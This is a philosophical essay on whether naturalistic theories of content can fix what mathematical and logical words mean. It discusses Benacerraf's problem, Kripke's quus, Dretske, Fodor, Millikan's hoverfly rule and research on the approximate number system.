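# Whether naturalistic theories can fix the content of abstract and mathematical concepts

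## What has to be fixed: which function, which structure, which objects

The content of a thought is what the thought is about, and so what would make it true. If John believes that the sun is bright, the content of his belief is that the sun is bright. Someone else could hope or doubt the same thing, and a French speaker could believe it. Philosophers usually take such contents to be made up of concepts, here a concept of the sun and a concept of brightness. A concept's referent is the thing or property it stands for. A naturalistic theory of content tries to explain why a belief has the content it has. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder 2009) describes the aim as finding the natural, scientifically accessible facts that make John's belief about the sun and its brightness. These might be causes, biological functions, dispositions to behave or facts of history. They cannot be facts about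 meaning, because meaning is what the theorist wants to explain.

Naturalistic theories have a fairly clear starting point for some concepts, such as red. Ripe tomatoes and other red things reflect light of certain wavelengths, which affects cells in the eye and tends to cause a certain brain state. That state mostly does not occur without red things. Similarly, Ryder explains that the height of a thermometer's alcohol column carries information about the temperature because the one makes the other certain or at least probable. On a tracking theory, a mental state represents what it covaries with, or what it has the function of covarying with. Such theories have trouble even with easy cases. A cow on a dark night can trigger someone's concept of a horse, and the theorist must explain why this is a mistaken thought about horses rather than a correct thought about horses-or-cows-at-night. Still,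 red things do cause thoughts about red, and theorists can hope to refine that causal relation.

Seven eggs can cause a perception, but the concept *seven* refers to a number, which most people conceive of as having no location, reflecting no light and never changing. There is also no situation from which the number is missing, so one cannot ask whether the concept comes and goes with it. Contact with groups of seven things can perhaps stand in for contact with the number, but a theorist would still have to explain how people get from the groups to the number, and then to numbers so large that nobody has met a group of that size.

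### Knowing about numbers and meaning them

The best-known statement of this difficulty is about knowledge. Paul Benacerraf's *Mathematical Truth* (1973) compares the sentence "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with the similar-looking "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is the sum of 1, 2 and 3.) The first is true because at least three large cities are older than the thing that "New York" names. If the second works the same way, its truth depends on how certain objects are related to the object that "17" names. Benacerraf thought a good theory should treat the two sentences alike, because otherwise mathematics would need its own theory of truth and its own explanation of why valid inferences are valid.

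Benacerraf also required the theory to make sense of how anyone can know mathematics, and he relied on a causal account of knowledge. For Hermione to know that the black thing in her hand is a truffle, its being a truffle must be part of the causal explanation of her belief. Nothing about 17 seems to be part of the causal explanation of anyone's beliefs. One could avoid the problem by defining mathematical truth as provability from certain axioms, since people can write proofs down and check them. But Benacerraf objected that one would still have to show that provability from those axioms amounts to truth. His dilemma is that theories that explain mathematical truth as we explain truth elsewhere make mathematical knowledge unintelligible, while theories that explain the knowledge fail to explain the truth.

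Few philosophers now accept the causal account of knowledge. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, points out that its originator, Alvin Goldman, meant it only for empirical knowledge, and that it does not handle general truths or distant events well. In 1989 Hartry Field restated Benacerraf's problem without relying on that account. Suppose that mathematical objects exist and that mathematicians have decent reasons for believing in them. Then mathematicians are remarkably reliable, since nearly every mathematical sentence that most of them accept is true. Proof explains part of this reliability, because theorems follow from axioms, but it does not explain why the accepted axioms are true. Field allowed that mathematicians reject axioms that lead to contradictions, which would explain why the remaining ones are consistent, but a consistent set of axioms can still be false.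 He argued that if it seems impossible in principle to explain the match between belief and fact, that is a reason to doubt that the objects exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, Ivan Kasa and Eileen Nutting object that Field still assumes the explanation would have to be causal, which brings back much of what he meant to leave out.

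One can explain how people know truths about numbers without explaining how their thoughts come to be about numbers at all. Benacerraf held a causal theory of reference as well as of knowledge, and so described the link between a speaker and what she knowingly says as "doubly causal". If reference to a thing always requires a causal connection with it, nobody can have even a false thought about 17, let alone know a true one. That result is more drastic than ignorance, but it is easier to resist, because causal theories of reference mostly describe how a name passes from one speaker to the next and leave open whether the person who introduced the name needed causal contact with its bearer. The philosopher W. D. Hart argued in reverse that, since people do refer to numbers and numbers cause nothing, causal theories of reference are false of numbers.

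Hart may be right, but his reply puts nothing in place of the causal link. Warren and Waxman (2016) press this point in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*. They deliberately model their challenge on Field's request for an explanation of mathematicians' reliability, asking instead what explains the fact, if it is one, that mathematical sentences have determinate truth values.

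A theory can explain how we know mathematical truths without explaining what mathematical words refer to. In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Mark Balaguer defends the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. On this view, any consistent theory is true of some objects, so mathematicians who avoid contradiction can hardly go wrong. Field conceded that this makes their knowledge intelligible. But having more objects doesn't help explain meaning, because it adds candidates for what "seven" refers to without explaining what picks one of them out.

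### Addition and quus

Saul Kripke posed the problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book that develops an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. (There is always some limit to what a person has added, and 57 keeps the example small.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that in the past you used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke called *quus*:

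- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If that is what you meant, the answer that agrees with your past meaning is 5. The sceptic does not dispute that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetic, whatever anyone thinks. It is also the correct use of your word, but only if you meant addition by "plus", which the sceptic questions.

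Your past answers do not settle whether you meant plus or quus, because every sum you ever worked out had both numbers below 57, where the two functions have the same value. You may reply that you had learned a general method, not a list of examples. To add x and y, you count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count them all. But you have also applied "count" to only finitely many heaps, so perhaps you meant *quount*, which agrees with counting on heaps of the sizes you had met but gives 5 for a heap formed by joining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can reinterpret the words of any further instruction you cite to explain "count" in the same way.

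Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus, rather than how you could know that you did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants you perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behaviour that could bear on what you meant, so better evidence would not answer the question. If you still cannot produce a fact that singles out addition, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. This is the standard interpretation, though Hannah Ginsborg disputes it. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises Ginsborg's view that the argument starts from your inability to know that "125" conforms to your earlier use. Anyone who wants to explain content by natural facts has to answer the standard version, since it remains even when nobody's knowledge is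 in doubt.

Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no facts about me determine that my "+" means addition rather than quaddition (the function "quus" stands for). The second is that if no facts determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition rather than quaddition. A naturalistic theorist will normally reject the first premise, and must then identify facts that do determine it. Those facts have to sort every possible answer, for every pair of numbers, into correct and incorrect, so that for 68 and 57 the answer 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition, and nearly everyone accepts it. Kripke also required the facts to show why you are justified in answering 125. Philosophers disagree about what that requirement amounts to and whether meaning is normative in the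 sense it seems to require.

The sceptic's argument doesn't depend on the number 57. If you have in fact added 68 and 57, or would certainly answer 125 if asked, the sceptic can define a new quus that agrees with addition on every pair of numbers small enough for you to add and gives 5 beyond that. This is the finitude problem, which Kripke used against theories that identify meaning with dispositions. The answers that people give or would give cover only finitely many cases, while addition has infinitely many. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, takes finitude to be the main difficulty that Kripke raised for physicalists. Infinitely many functions, quus₁, quus₂, quus₃ and so on, differ from addition only at numbers too large for us to compute. "Two plus two equals four" and "two quus₁ two equals four" are different contents, and both are true. Pautz asks how physical facts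 could make it the case that you believe the first rather than the second.

### Three choices, and some smaller words

Quus makes the problem vivid, but the function is only one of the things that a theory of arithmetical content has to settle.

*Which function does "plus" express?* Here the plainest sums are at stake. If "plus" meant quus, "68 plus 57 is 125" would be false.

*Which structure does "number" pick out?* Arithmetic is about a sequence with a first member, in which every member has a successor and can be reached from the first in finitely many steps. The usual axioms hold of that sequence, but in their first-order form they also hold of nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Sums of ordinary numbers come out the same in these models as in the standard sequence, so a person's calculations fit both equally well, even if she never makes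 a mistake. The structures can differ in the truth value of certain sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and mathematicians know how to construct such sentences.

*Which objects, if any, do numerals name?* The logician Gottlob Frege argued that numerals name objects. We speak of "the number 1" as we speak of "the Moon", and equations such as 1 + 1 = 2 look like statements of identity. But "Jupiter has four moons" seems to describe how many moons there are without naming anything called four. And if numerals are names, there are many collections of objects they could name, including, as Benacerraf pointed out in 1965, quite different collections of sets. As long as the objects are in the right order, swapping one collection for another doesn't change the truth value of any sentence of pure arithmetic. The swap affects only odd questions, such as whether seven has members.

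So someone could show that "plus" does not mean quus without addressing nonstandard models, or establish which structure is meant without settling which objects make it up.

The ordinary logical words raise the same difficulty:

- "Or" might make a compound true whenever at least one side is true, or it might do so only for sentences short enough for a human being to consider.
- "Not" might reverse the truth value of every sentence, or only of the sentences that someone will at some time deny.
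- "All" might range over everything there is, or over a smaller totality that happens to include whatever the speaker will ever think about.

It is also hard to fix which function "or" expresses, even though its truth table has just four rows, because speakers could apply the table to infinitely many sentences and have applied it to only finitely many.

These words also bear on the choice of function. Schoolchildren learn that it makes no difference how one groups the numbers in a sum, but this law is false of quus. Grouping 50 with 10 first gives 60 quus 1, which is 5. Grouping 10 with 1 first gives 50 quus 11, which is 61. A similar example works wherever the sceptic puts the boundary. Accepting the law for all numbers therefore seems to rule out quus, provided that "all numbers" is unrestricted. If the phrase covered only the numbers up to 28, the law would hold of quus as well. A theorist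 who uses general laws to settle what "plus" means therefore has to explain what settles the meaning of "all".

### What would count as success

Warren and Waxman count a sentence as determinately true when it is true on every admissible interpretation, that is, on every assignment of referents compatible with what the words mean. This suggests an ambitious standard, full determinacy, which a theory meets for arithmetic if the facts it cites fix a single truth value for every arithmetical sentence. A more modest standard requires determinacy only for ordinary use, so the sums people do and the general laws they rely on would be determinate, but some remote sentences might not be. A theorist could also accept that several interpretations remain admissible. Unlike someone who has simply failed to find an answer, this theorist would explain which interpretations remain and why the indeterminacy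 does no harm in practice.

The three choices call for different standards. It would be a poor result if nothing made "plus" mean addition rather than quus. Ryder suggests that a theory of content should not imply that we are usually radically mistaken about the contents of our own mental states, at least without a convincing explanation of the error, and people certainly take themselves to mean addition. The case is less clear for the structure of the numbers. Most mathematicians would be unhappy to hear that "finite" has no determinate meaning, but no everyday calculation depends on its having one. Indeterminacy about which objects numerals name seems quite acceptable if it is explained, since it puts no theorem at risk.

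Warren and Waxman also restrict what may appear in the explanation. They hold that a naturalist cannot give abstract objects an essential role in explaining what people mean, or credit human beings with causal powers that no computer could have. Someone who believes in numbers can still meet both restrictions, as long as the explanation does not depend on the numbers themselves. The restrictions do rule out the reply that people simply grasp the number series and that their grasp needs no account. Kripke's own response, on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking for facts that fix what someone means and to describe instead the conditions under which a community will agree that someone means addition. This response accepts the sceptic's conclusion and does not meet any of these standards.

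Where might the required facts come from? One line of thought proceeds by elimination:

1. People mean addition by "plus", and they think about numbers.
2. Numbers and functions cause nothing, so no theory that relies on tracking them can explain this.
3. What people do with "plus", and what they would do, covers finitely many cases, and infinitely many functions fit those cases.
4. The only other facts that could select addition concern inferential role, naturalness or conscious experience.
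5. So at least one of these does the work.

On the first proposal, a word gets its meaning from the inferences people are prepared to make with it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, you understand "brother" if you are ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling". The appeal to naturalness, which goes back to David Lewis, holds that some functions and properties mark real similarities better than others do, and that words express the better ones, other things being equal. A word would then express addition rather than quus because quus is gerrymandered. James Shaw's related answer, as Verheggen reports it, is that addition is the most regular continuation of the sums people have already done. Galen Strawson appeals to experience. In a passage Pautz quotes, he asks how the experience of thinking can make a thought determinately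 about the number 2, and replies, "It just can."

Pautz criticises a narrower argument of this kind, in which George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson conclude that only the conscious character of thinking can fix what people believe and mean. He objects that they neither rule out the physicalist theories one by one nor give a reason in principle why all such theories must fail, and that they largely overlook the contribution of ordinary sensory experience. The wider argument is open to similar complaints. Tracking theories may be able to draw on perceived quantities more than step 2 allows. A theorist may find a principled way to idealise human dispositions so that they extend beyond what anyone could live long enough to do. Step 4 also leaves out candidates such as the view that meaning addition is a basic state that nothing else explains, and Field's suggestion that the physical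 world, if time goes on without end, could fix what "finitely many" means. Inferential role may also face the finitude problem. People draw finitely many inferences with "plus" and are disposed to draw finitely many more, so anyone who appeals to inference must explain how a rule can apply to cases beyond the inferences people make or are disposed to make.

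## Causal and evolutionary theories applied to number and logic

Some tracking theories do not require a state to be an effect of what it represents, so the argument by elimination cannot exclude them merely because numbers and functions cause nothing. Fred Dretske's theory requires a reliable correlation, and Ruth Millikan's requires a correspondence that was useful in the past. Both theories still have trouble with mathematics, for reasons that depend on the details of these conditions.

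### Dretske on information

Dretske began with a relation he called indication. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state R indicates that C is the case if and only if the probability of C, given R, is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. C need not cause R, since the two might have a common cause, and it need not be a law of nature that C accompanies R. For example, if the doorbells in one neighbourhood ring only when someone is at the door, their ringing indicates a visitor, even if squirrels could set off doorbells of another kind. Indication leaves no room for error, because R cannot indicate C unless C is the case. Dretske therefore proposed that R represents C if R has the *function* of indicating C, which it acquires when evolution or learning recruits it because it indicates C.

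Suppose C is the fact that seven is prime. Seven is prime in every possible situation, so the probability of C is one whatever else happens. Every state therefore indicates that seven is prime, including thoughts about seven, thoughts about eight and toothaches. Since all states meet the condition, meeting it could not be the reason one state is recruited rather than another. The theory does better with the fact that there are seven eggs in the nest, which is sometimes false. The brain has a sense of quantity that might give states the function of indicating such facts, though this would not yet explain thoughts about the number itself.

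The difficulty with "plus" is that addition and quus both meet Dretske's condition. Suppose a system in a child's brain enters a different state for each total when she looks at two heaps of marbles. All the heaps she learns from contain fewer than 57 marbles, so the system's state indicates x quus y as reliably as x + y. Dretske's condition does not require a law, so it is enough that the match holds wherever the learning takes place.

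A state can indicate that it is not raining, but this gives content to the whole state without showing that any part of it means "not". Dretske's theory also has trouble with "or". As Ryder explains, a signal that carries some piece of information usually carries more general information as well. For example, anything that indicates a dog also indicates a dog or a fox. Dretske had to keep such disjunctions out of the content of ordinary thoughts about dogs, so he could not also use them to explain how someone deliberately thinks "a dog or a fox".

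### Fodor on laws

Jerry Fodor's theory relies on laws connecting things in the world with mental symbols. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which cause came first.

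A fox in poor light can cause a "dog" thought, but only because dogs cause "dog" thoughts. If dogs stopped causing them, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause them even if foxes didn't.

"Seven", "plus" and "not" all fail clause 1, because numbers and functions don't cause anything. A defender of Fodor could replace the number with the property of having seven members, which a clutch of eggs can have and which might figure in a law. Clause 2 would then require that the numeral "7" and the question "What is three plus four?" cause thoughts of seven only because collections of seven do. This is believable for seven but not for 6,857. People think of that number because of numerals and calculations, and hardly anyone has recognised a collection of that size by sight.

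For "plus", one might similarly appeal to situations in which quantities add up, but then clause 2 fails. The encyclopedia illustrates why with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart. Anything that stopped one from causing a certain thought would have stopped the other, so the dependence ran both ways and the thought could be about neither mineral. Addition and quus are in the same position if they differ only at quantities too large for anyone to handle. People think "not" when the milk is missing and when a rumour turns out to be false, and it is hard to see what these occasions have in common that could figure in a law, except negation itself.

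Causal theorists usually accept that their conditions do not cover logic and mathematics. They reply that the conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so abstract concepts can get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from inferential role. The encyclopedia calls a similar reply ad hoc for the concept *unicorn*, but abstractness at least gives a reason for making an exception. The appeal to inferential role also has some independent support in the case of logical words. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues that inferential role has done little to naturalise content in general, because it is hard to find inferences that everyone with a concept makes and that distinguish it from other concepts. He allows a possible exception for logical constants such as "not" and "or", but does not extend it to "seven" or "plus".

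### Neander and Millikan on biological function

Teleosemantic theories base their standard of correctness on biological function. Karen Neander (1991) defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped ancestors reproduce and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function. A heart that cannot pump still has that function, so the theory allows for error.

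Neander's own theory of content is causal as well as evolutionary. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives her condition for a state R of a sensory system to mean that C is present:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer the sense organs, such as light reflected from C, this was because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

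A system responds to C only if C causes it to do something. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, so its signal means that such a thing is present. The signal does not mean "food", because the system is not sensitive to nutritional value and so cannot have been selected for that sensitivity. "Seven", "plus" and "not" fail clause 1 for the same reason. Their failure does not refute Neander's theory, because she restricted it to sensory and perceptual states. *Teleo-Inferentialism* (Hlobil 2022) quotes her as granting that the most sophisticated kinds of thought may be connected with the rest of nature in ways "too complicated and various to be comprehended, at least for now."

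Millikan intends her theory to cover all representations, and it does not require that a state be caused by what it represents. One system produces representations and another uses them. Honeybees dance in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. They find nectar when the dance corresponds to the nectar's location under a certain rule, and this rule gives each dance its content. In general, a representation means that C is the case if its corresponding to C, under a rule that covers all the related representations, helps explain how its users succeeded in the past.

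"Seven" can contribute to such successes. A shepherd who believes that seven wolves are near, and fetches enough help for seven, does well if there are seven. But the explanation mentions wolves and how many there are, and it is not clear that it also needs a number as a separate thing. Pure arithmetic is harder still to account for. Frogs would have caught nothing without oxygen, yet the frog's signal does not mean that there is oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters explain this by saying that a signal's content must be specific to it and must not normally hold when the signal is absent. But seven is always prime, so this restriction excludes every truth of arithmetic as well as oxygen. Millikan seems to prefer another solution, which requires the producer to be sensitive to something that carries information about the content. This does not help either, because nothing that reaches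 the senses carries information about primes in particular.

"Plus" and "not" would have to get their content from how they change what a representation should correspond to. Adding "not" to a representation that should correspond to rain might produce one that should correspond to the absence of rain. Millikan can allow this, since on her theory changes in a representation match changes in what it represents. But past successful uses of these words fit more than one rule. A deviant "not" that negates only sentences someone will at some time deny would have served equally well, since people who used "not" were denying the sentence they applied it to.

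Unlike the causal theorists, Millikan cannot easily turn to inferential role. Hlobil quotes her as writing in 1984 that a belief's intentionality (its being about something) "has nothing whatever to do with its role in inference". So she has to show that a finite history of successes can pick out one rule.

### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, tries to show just this. She agrees with Kripke that dispositions do not determine what someone means by "plus". Apart from the finitude problem, people are disposed to make mistakes, and even to miscorrect themselves, so their dispositions do not supply a standard that their answers could fail to meet. Millikan takes the standard to be a purpose. On her view, to mean addition is to have the purpose of following the rule for adding. A person cannot have stated every such purpose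 to herself, even in thought, because the statement would itself need interpreting. Some purposes must therefore be unexpressed, and Millikan argues that these are biological.

Her example is the male hoverfly. He hovers in one spot and darts off after passing females, and after a good many pebbles and distant birds. He does not fly towards the target but turns so as to intercept it. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at roughly the same distance, about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at a constant rate. Given these facts, geometry determines which way he should turn:

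turn = angle of the target's image from the centre of his retina − one tenth of the image's angular velocity ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the first two terms give 50°, and the male has to turn 130° in the opposite direction. The biologists Collett and Land found that males follow this rule whether they chase a female, a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

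In Millikan's view, the male hoverfly has the purpose of conforming to the rule because his turning mechanism spread through the species partly by producing turns that conformed to it, which brought males and females together. He almost certainly does not consult an inner statement of the rule. Having a purpose is also different from having a disposition. Hoverflies are disposed to squash when someone steps on them, but that is not one of their purposes, and a blind male has the purpose of following the rule but no disposition to do so. If the wind blows a male to the correct angle, he conforms to the rule only by accident.

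Millikan then constructs a counterpart of quus. Suppose no male hoverfly in history ever met a female whose image moved clockwise across his retina at between 500° and 510° per second. The *quoverfly rule* requires a male to stay put at these velocities and to follow the ordinary rule at all others. It fits every past success. Millikan denies that the hoverfly has a purpose of conforming to this rule, because conforming to it is not how his ancestors caught females. A complication that can be dropped from an explanation without weakening it contributes nothing to it. A fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm because of the fur. Adding that the coat is red, or that the fur does this "in the winter", does not improve the explanation.

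Millikan also considers a version in which the mechanism has a blind spot, so that no male can respond to velocities in that band. The quoverfly rule then fits what all normal males are disposed to do as well as what their ancestors did. She still holds that their purpose is to follow the ordinary rule, since staying put never helped any male reproduce. This bears on the finitude problem because, if a hoverfly's purpose can extend to velocities he cannot respond to, a person's purpose might extend to numbers she cannot add.

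### Does history favour the simple rule?

The ancestral males met no velocities in the missing band, so the difference between the two rules there did not affect their success. A critic can therefore offer a third explanation, that the males turned by the formula at the velocities they met. If that explanation is complete, the mechanism may have no purpose for the remaining velocities. Millikan can reply that "at the velocities they met" adds nothing to the explanation, just as "in the winter" adds nothing to an explanation of how fur insulates, since fur insulates by the same law in summer. And if a female had crossed a male's retina at 505° per second, he would have intercepted her by turning according to the formula, but not by staying put.

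This reply is fairly convincing for hoverflies, but it assumes that the ordinary rule is simpler than the quoverfly rule. Someone who took the quoverfly rule as basic could describe the ordinary rule as that rule plus an exception. Millikan acknowledges the assumption and says that it rests on a distinction between natural and artificial properties, or between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold. She adds that defending this distinction is not her project. The history of successes is therefore not enough to settle which rule is correct without an appeal to naturalness. Millikan applies naturalness to the explanation of reproductive success, whereas Lewis applied it to meaning. Biologists also need some such distinction, and it would be odd to forbid it only to a theorist of content.

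Fodor argued that even this help is not enough. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving, snapping at either is equally useful. He concluded that one can describe the function either way, and that content which depends on a choice of description is not naturalised. Neander answers by asking which property the frog's eye is sensitive to. She cannot give that answer for plus and quus, because nobody's brain is causally sensitive to either function. That leaves Millikan's appeal to the best explanation, which can support a different content from the one expected. For example, defenders of teleosemantics say that rabbits survive by detecting dogs rather than dog-lookalikes, because it is dogs that eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar replied that a properly accurate explanation would mention predators with certain characteristics, not dogs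 as such. Similarly, the best explanation of why doing sums is useful might mention getting the right totals for the quantities people deal with, which is true of plus and of any quus that differs from it only for larger quantities.

Arithmetic also differs from the fly case in two ways. A female at 505° per second would have been worth catching, so in a clear sense the formula is the right rule for the missing band. It is much less clear what anyone would gain by adding two numbers too long to write down. Angles and velocities also have a limited range, while the numbers have no upper bound.

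### Learned rules

People do not inherit a mechanism for addition as hoverflies inherit one for turning. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape individual mental representations of any kind, since brains are plastic and differ greatly between people. If selection did work in such detail, people would be born with ideas of cars and film stars. Millikan answers that selection acts on general mechanisms for learning, which then give new purposes to what they produce.

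Millikan illustrates this with rats. A rat that falls ill after eating something will later avoid anything with the same taste. If it ate soap before falling ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if soap has never made a rat ill and the real cause was an infection. The inherited rule is "avoid the taste of what you ate before you fell ill", and the rat's experience supplies the taste. Millikan calls such functions derived. They are also relational, because what the mechanism has to produce depends on the circumstances. Her other example is the octopus, whose skin has the function of matching whatever background it is on, including one that no octopus has met before.

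On this view, people inherit very general rules for forming concepts, and these rules combine with their training in arithmetic to determine what they mean by "plus". Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover the rules. She argues that human intentions must be a kind of biological purpose, since otherwise the system of belief and desire would be an accidental by-product of systems that evolved for something else. So unless arithmetic results from a complete breakdown of our cognitive systems, people have some biological purpose when they respond to "plus". To the question of how she knows that this purpose is to add, Millikan replies that if we all meant quus, "plus" would mean quus, and we would report this by saying "we all mean plus". That may be a fair answer to a question about knowledge, but it does not identify the fact that makes addition the function we mean.

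The rat's rule contains a gap, "the taste of what you ate", which the taste of soap fills. A comparable rule for learning arithmetic might be "go on in the same way as in the examples". Kripke's sceptic will ask what counts as the same way, since someone who computes quus also goes on in the same way by the standard of quus. Fodor raises a similar objection to Dretske's account of learned functions. Suppose a pupil has been trained to respond to dogs, and after the training ends she mistakes a fox for a dog. The fox would have set off the same internal state if she had seen it just before the training ended, so she may equally well have learned to detect dogs or foxes. Replying that the teacher meant dogs explains the pupil's content by the teacher's, and the same problem arises for a teacher of arithmetic, who has also added only finitely many numbers.

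Still, the appeal to general mechanisms counts against Kripke's original quus, which departs from addition exactly where the pupil's examples stop. Animals that learn from examples regularly go on to new cases. Those that changed course wherever their examples ran out would often have done badly, so selection favoured those that carried on as before. A mechanism that produced such breaks would therefore have had a poor record in other matters. But if the sceptic moves the break beyond every number that human beings can handle, it could never have helped or harmed any ancestor. The mechanism's record is then the same on either hypothesis, and only the preference for simple explanations favours addition.

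Some learned concepts may have indeterminate content on Millikan's theory even when they concern physical things. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, argues that her theory does not settle whether a concept such as *helium* refers to the element directly or through a description, and that she could settle this only by giving up her naturalism. He recommends limiting the theory to a smaller range of concepts. Number concepts would presumably fall outside that range, since numbers lack the physical effects that helium has.

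Hlobil keeps Millikan's biology but gives up the idea that each concept must map onto part of reality. He holds that the content of "plus" consists in the norms for reasoning with it. These norms belong to the capacity a person would acquire from her training if her innate ability to learn worked without defect. Hlobil says that normal training in arithmetic leads human beings to addition. A Martian with a physically identical ability might acquire quaddition from the same training, because what counts as a defect depends on the kind of creature. Hlobil agrees with Lewis that addition is the default, but he holds that this is because human beings naturally learn it, not because it is a more natural function in itself.

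The proposal would explain how "plus" has a standard for infinitely many cases, provided that something makes addition the result of learning without defect. Hlobil assumes that addition is the result. He grants that an opponent may be right that no naturalistic description of the learning capacity guarantees this, if the description has to avoid evaluative terms. But he allows evaluative descriptions such as "being non-defective only if it yields a capacity for addition", and defends a broader naturalism in which capacities with such standards are simply part of nature. That may be a reasonable view of capacities, but it takes for granted that the standard is addition rather than quus, which a naturalistic theory of content was meant to explain.

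## From perceived quantities to counting words

Numbers have no effects, but how many rivals an animal faces can matter to it, and many animals respond to such differences in quantity. These responses give tracking theories their best chance of explaining some numerical content. How much the theories explain depends on which quantities people and animals respond to and how precisely.

### Two ways of perceiving how many

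Most psychologists believe that humans and many other animals have an *approximate number system*, which lets them compare collections without counting. It obeys Weber's law, which means that how easily one can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. The philosophers Clarke and Beck (2021) point out in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* that 8 is easier to tell from 10 than 10 is from 12, while 10 is as easy to tell from 5 as from 20.

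Suppose that a woman's estimates of a collection's size scatter around the true size with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of that size. According to Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), college students do about this well. If her errors are independent and follow a normal curve, she will correctly pick the larger of two collections:

- more than 99 per cent of the time for 8 and 16;
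- about 80 per cent of the time for 10 and 12, and equally often for 50 and 60;
- about 50.2 per cent of the time for 999 and 1,000, where guessing would give 50.

Her ability fades gradually, and there is no size at which it stops.

Infants have the same ability in a cruder form. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-olds displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. The infants then looked longer at 16 dots or at 4, but not at 12. Infants who had grown used to 16 dots noticed a change to 32 or to 8, but not to 24. The experimenters controlled for brightness, density and dot size. Precision improves with age. *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number* (2025) gives the ratio needed to tell two quantities apart as 1:3 for newborns, 2:3 at ten months, 5:6 at six years and up to 9:10 for adults.

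People also seem to have a separate system for keeping track of individual objects, which is exact but can handle only three or four at a time. In an experiment reported in *Crossing the Boundary* (2025), infants of ten to twelve months watched experimenters put crackers into two containers. The infants crawled to the container with 2 or 3 crackers rather than the one with 1, but they chose at random between 1 and 4, although infants of that age can tell apart much closer ratios when they compare large collections. On the usual explanation, the visual system has only a few *indexes*, which work like pointing fingers, and it assigns one to each object. Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, stress that three active indexes do not yet represent three. Each points to its own object, and nothing in the system stands for how many there are.

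### What the approximate system represents

Some critics deny that the approximate system represents number. Twenty dots usually cover a larger area than ten, and people's estimates shift when experimenters change the size or spacing of the dots. If the system represented only quantities such as area and spacing, there would be no perception of number for a tracking theory to use.

Most of the evidence suggests that the approximate number system tracks number rather than area. Newborns who have heard a series of tones look for different lengths of time at a display depending on whether it matches the tones in number, and tones have no area. Adults underestimate how many dots they see when thin lines join some of the dots into dumbbells. A small gap in each line greatly weakens the effect, although it hardly changes the total area. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness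 effect in the ANS* (2026) attributes the effect to the way people group what they see into objects. Clarke and Beck connect this with Frege's point that one can weigh the shoes in a closet without deciding how to divide them up, but has to choose between shoes and pairs to say how many there are. The approximate system is sensitive to this choice of unit, which makes it hard to describe as a measure of area.

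The philosopher Tyler Burge agrees that the system represents something more abstract than area, but he doubts that it represents number. He suggests that it represents *pure magnitudes*, an idea from the ancient Greek theory attributed to Eudoxus. Pure magnitudes can be larger or smaller and stand in ratios, but they are not specified as either discrete, like numbers, or continuous, like lengths. If Burge is right, a child would have to get the idea of separate whole numbers from somewhere else. Clarke and Beck object that pure magnitudes leave out the system's sensitivity to units. Burge could reply that the system picks out units in making its estimate, but that the estimate is still of a pure magnitude. Clarke and Beck make a similar distinction when they say that vision represents depth and not just the cues it uses to work out depth.

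Clarke and Beck hold that the system represents ordinary numbers imprecisely, much as vision represents distances imprecisely. They argue that it represents fractions too. Six-month-olds who have seen many displays with four blue pellets to each yellow shape, in varying totals, look longer when the ratio changes to 2:1. *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation* (2026) suggests that adults may take nine half-objects as 4.5. Clarke and Beck find no evidence that the system represents irrational numbers such as √2. If they are right, perception supplies numerical content but does not single out the whole numbers. Even then, one perceives the apples as seven in number and does not perceive the number seven itself. A commentary, *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021), argues that one can explain just as much by saying that people perceive multitudes of objects, which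 would leave numbers out.

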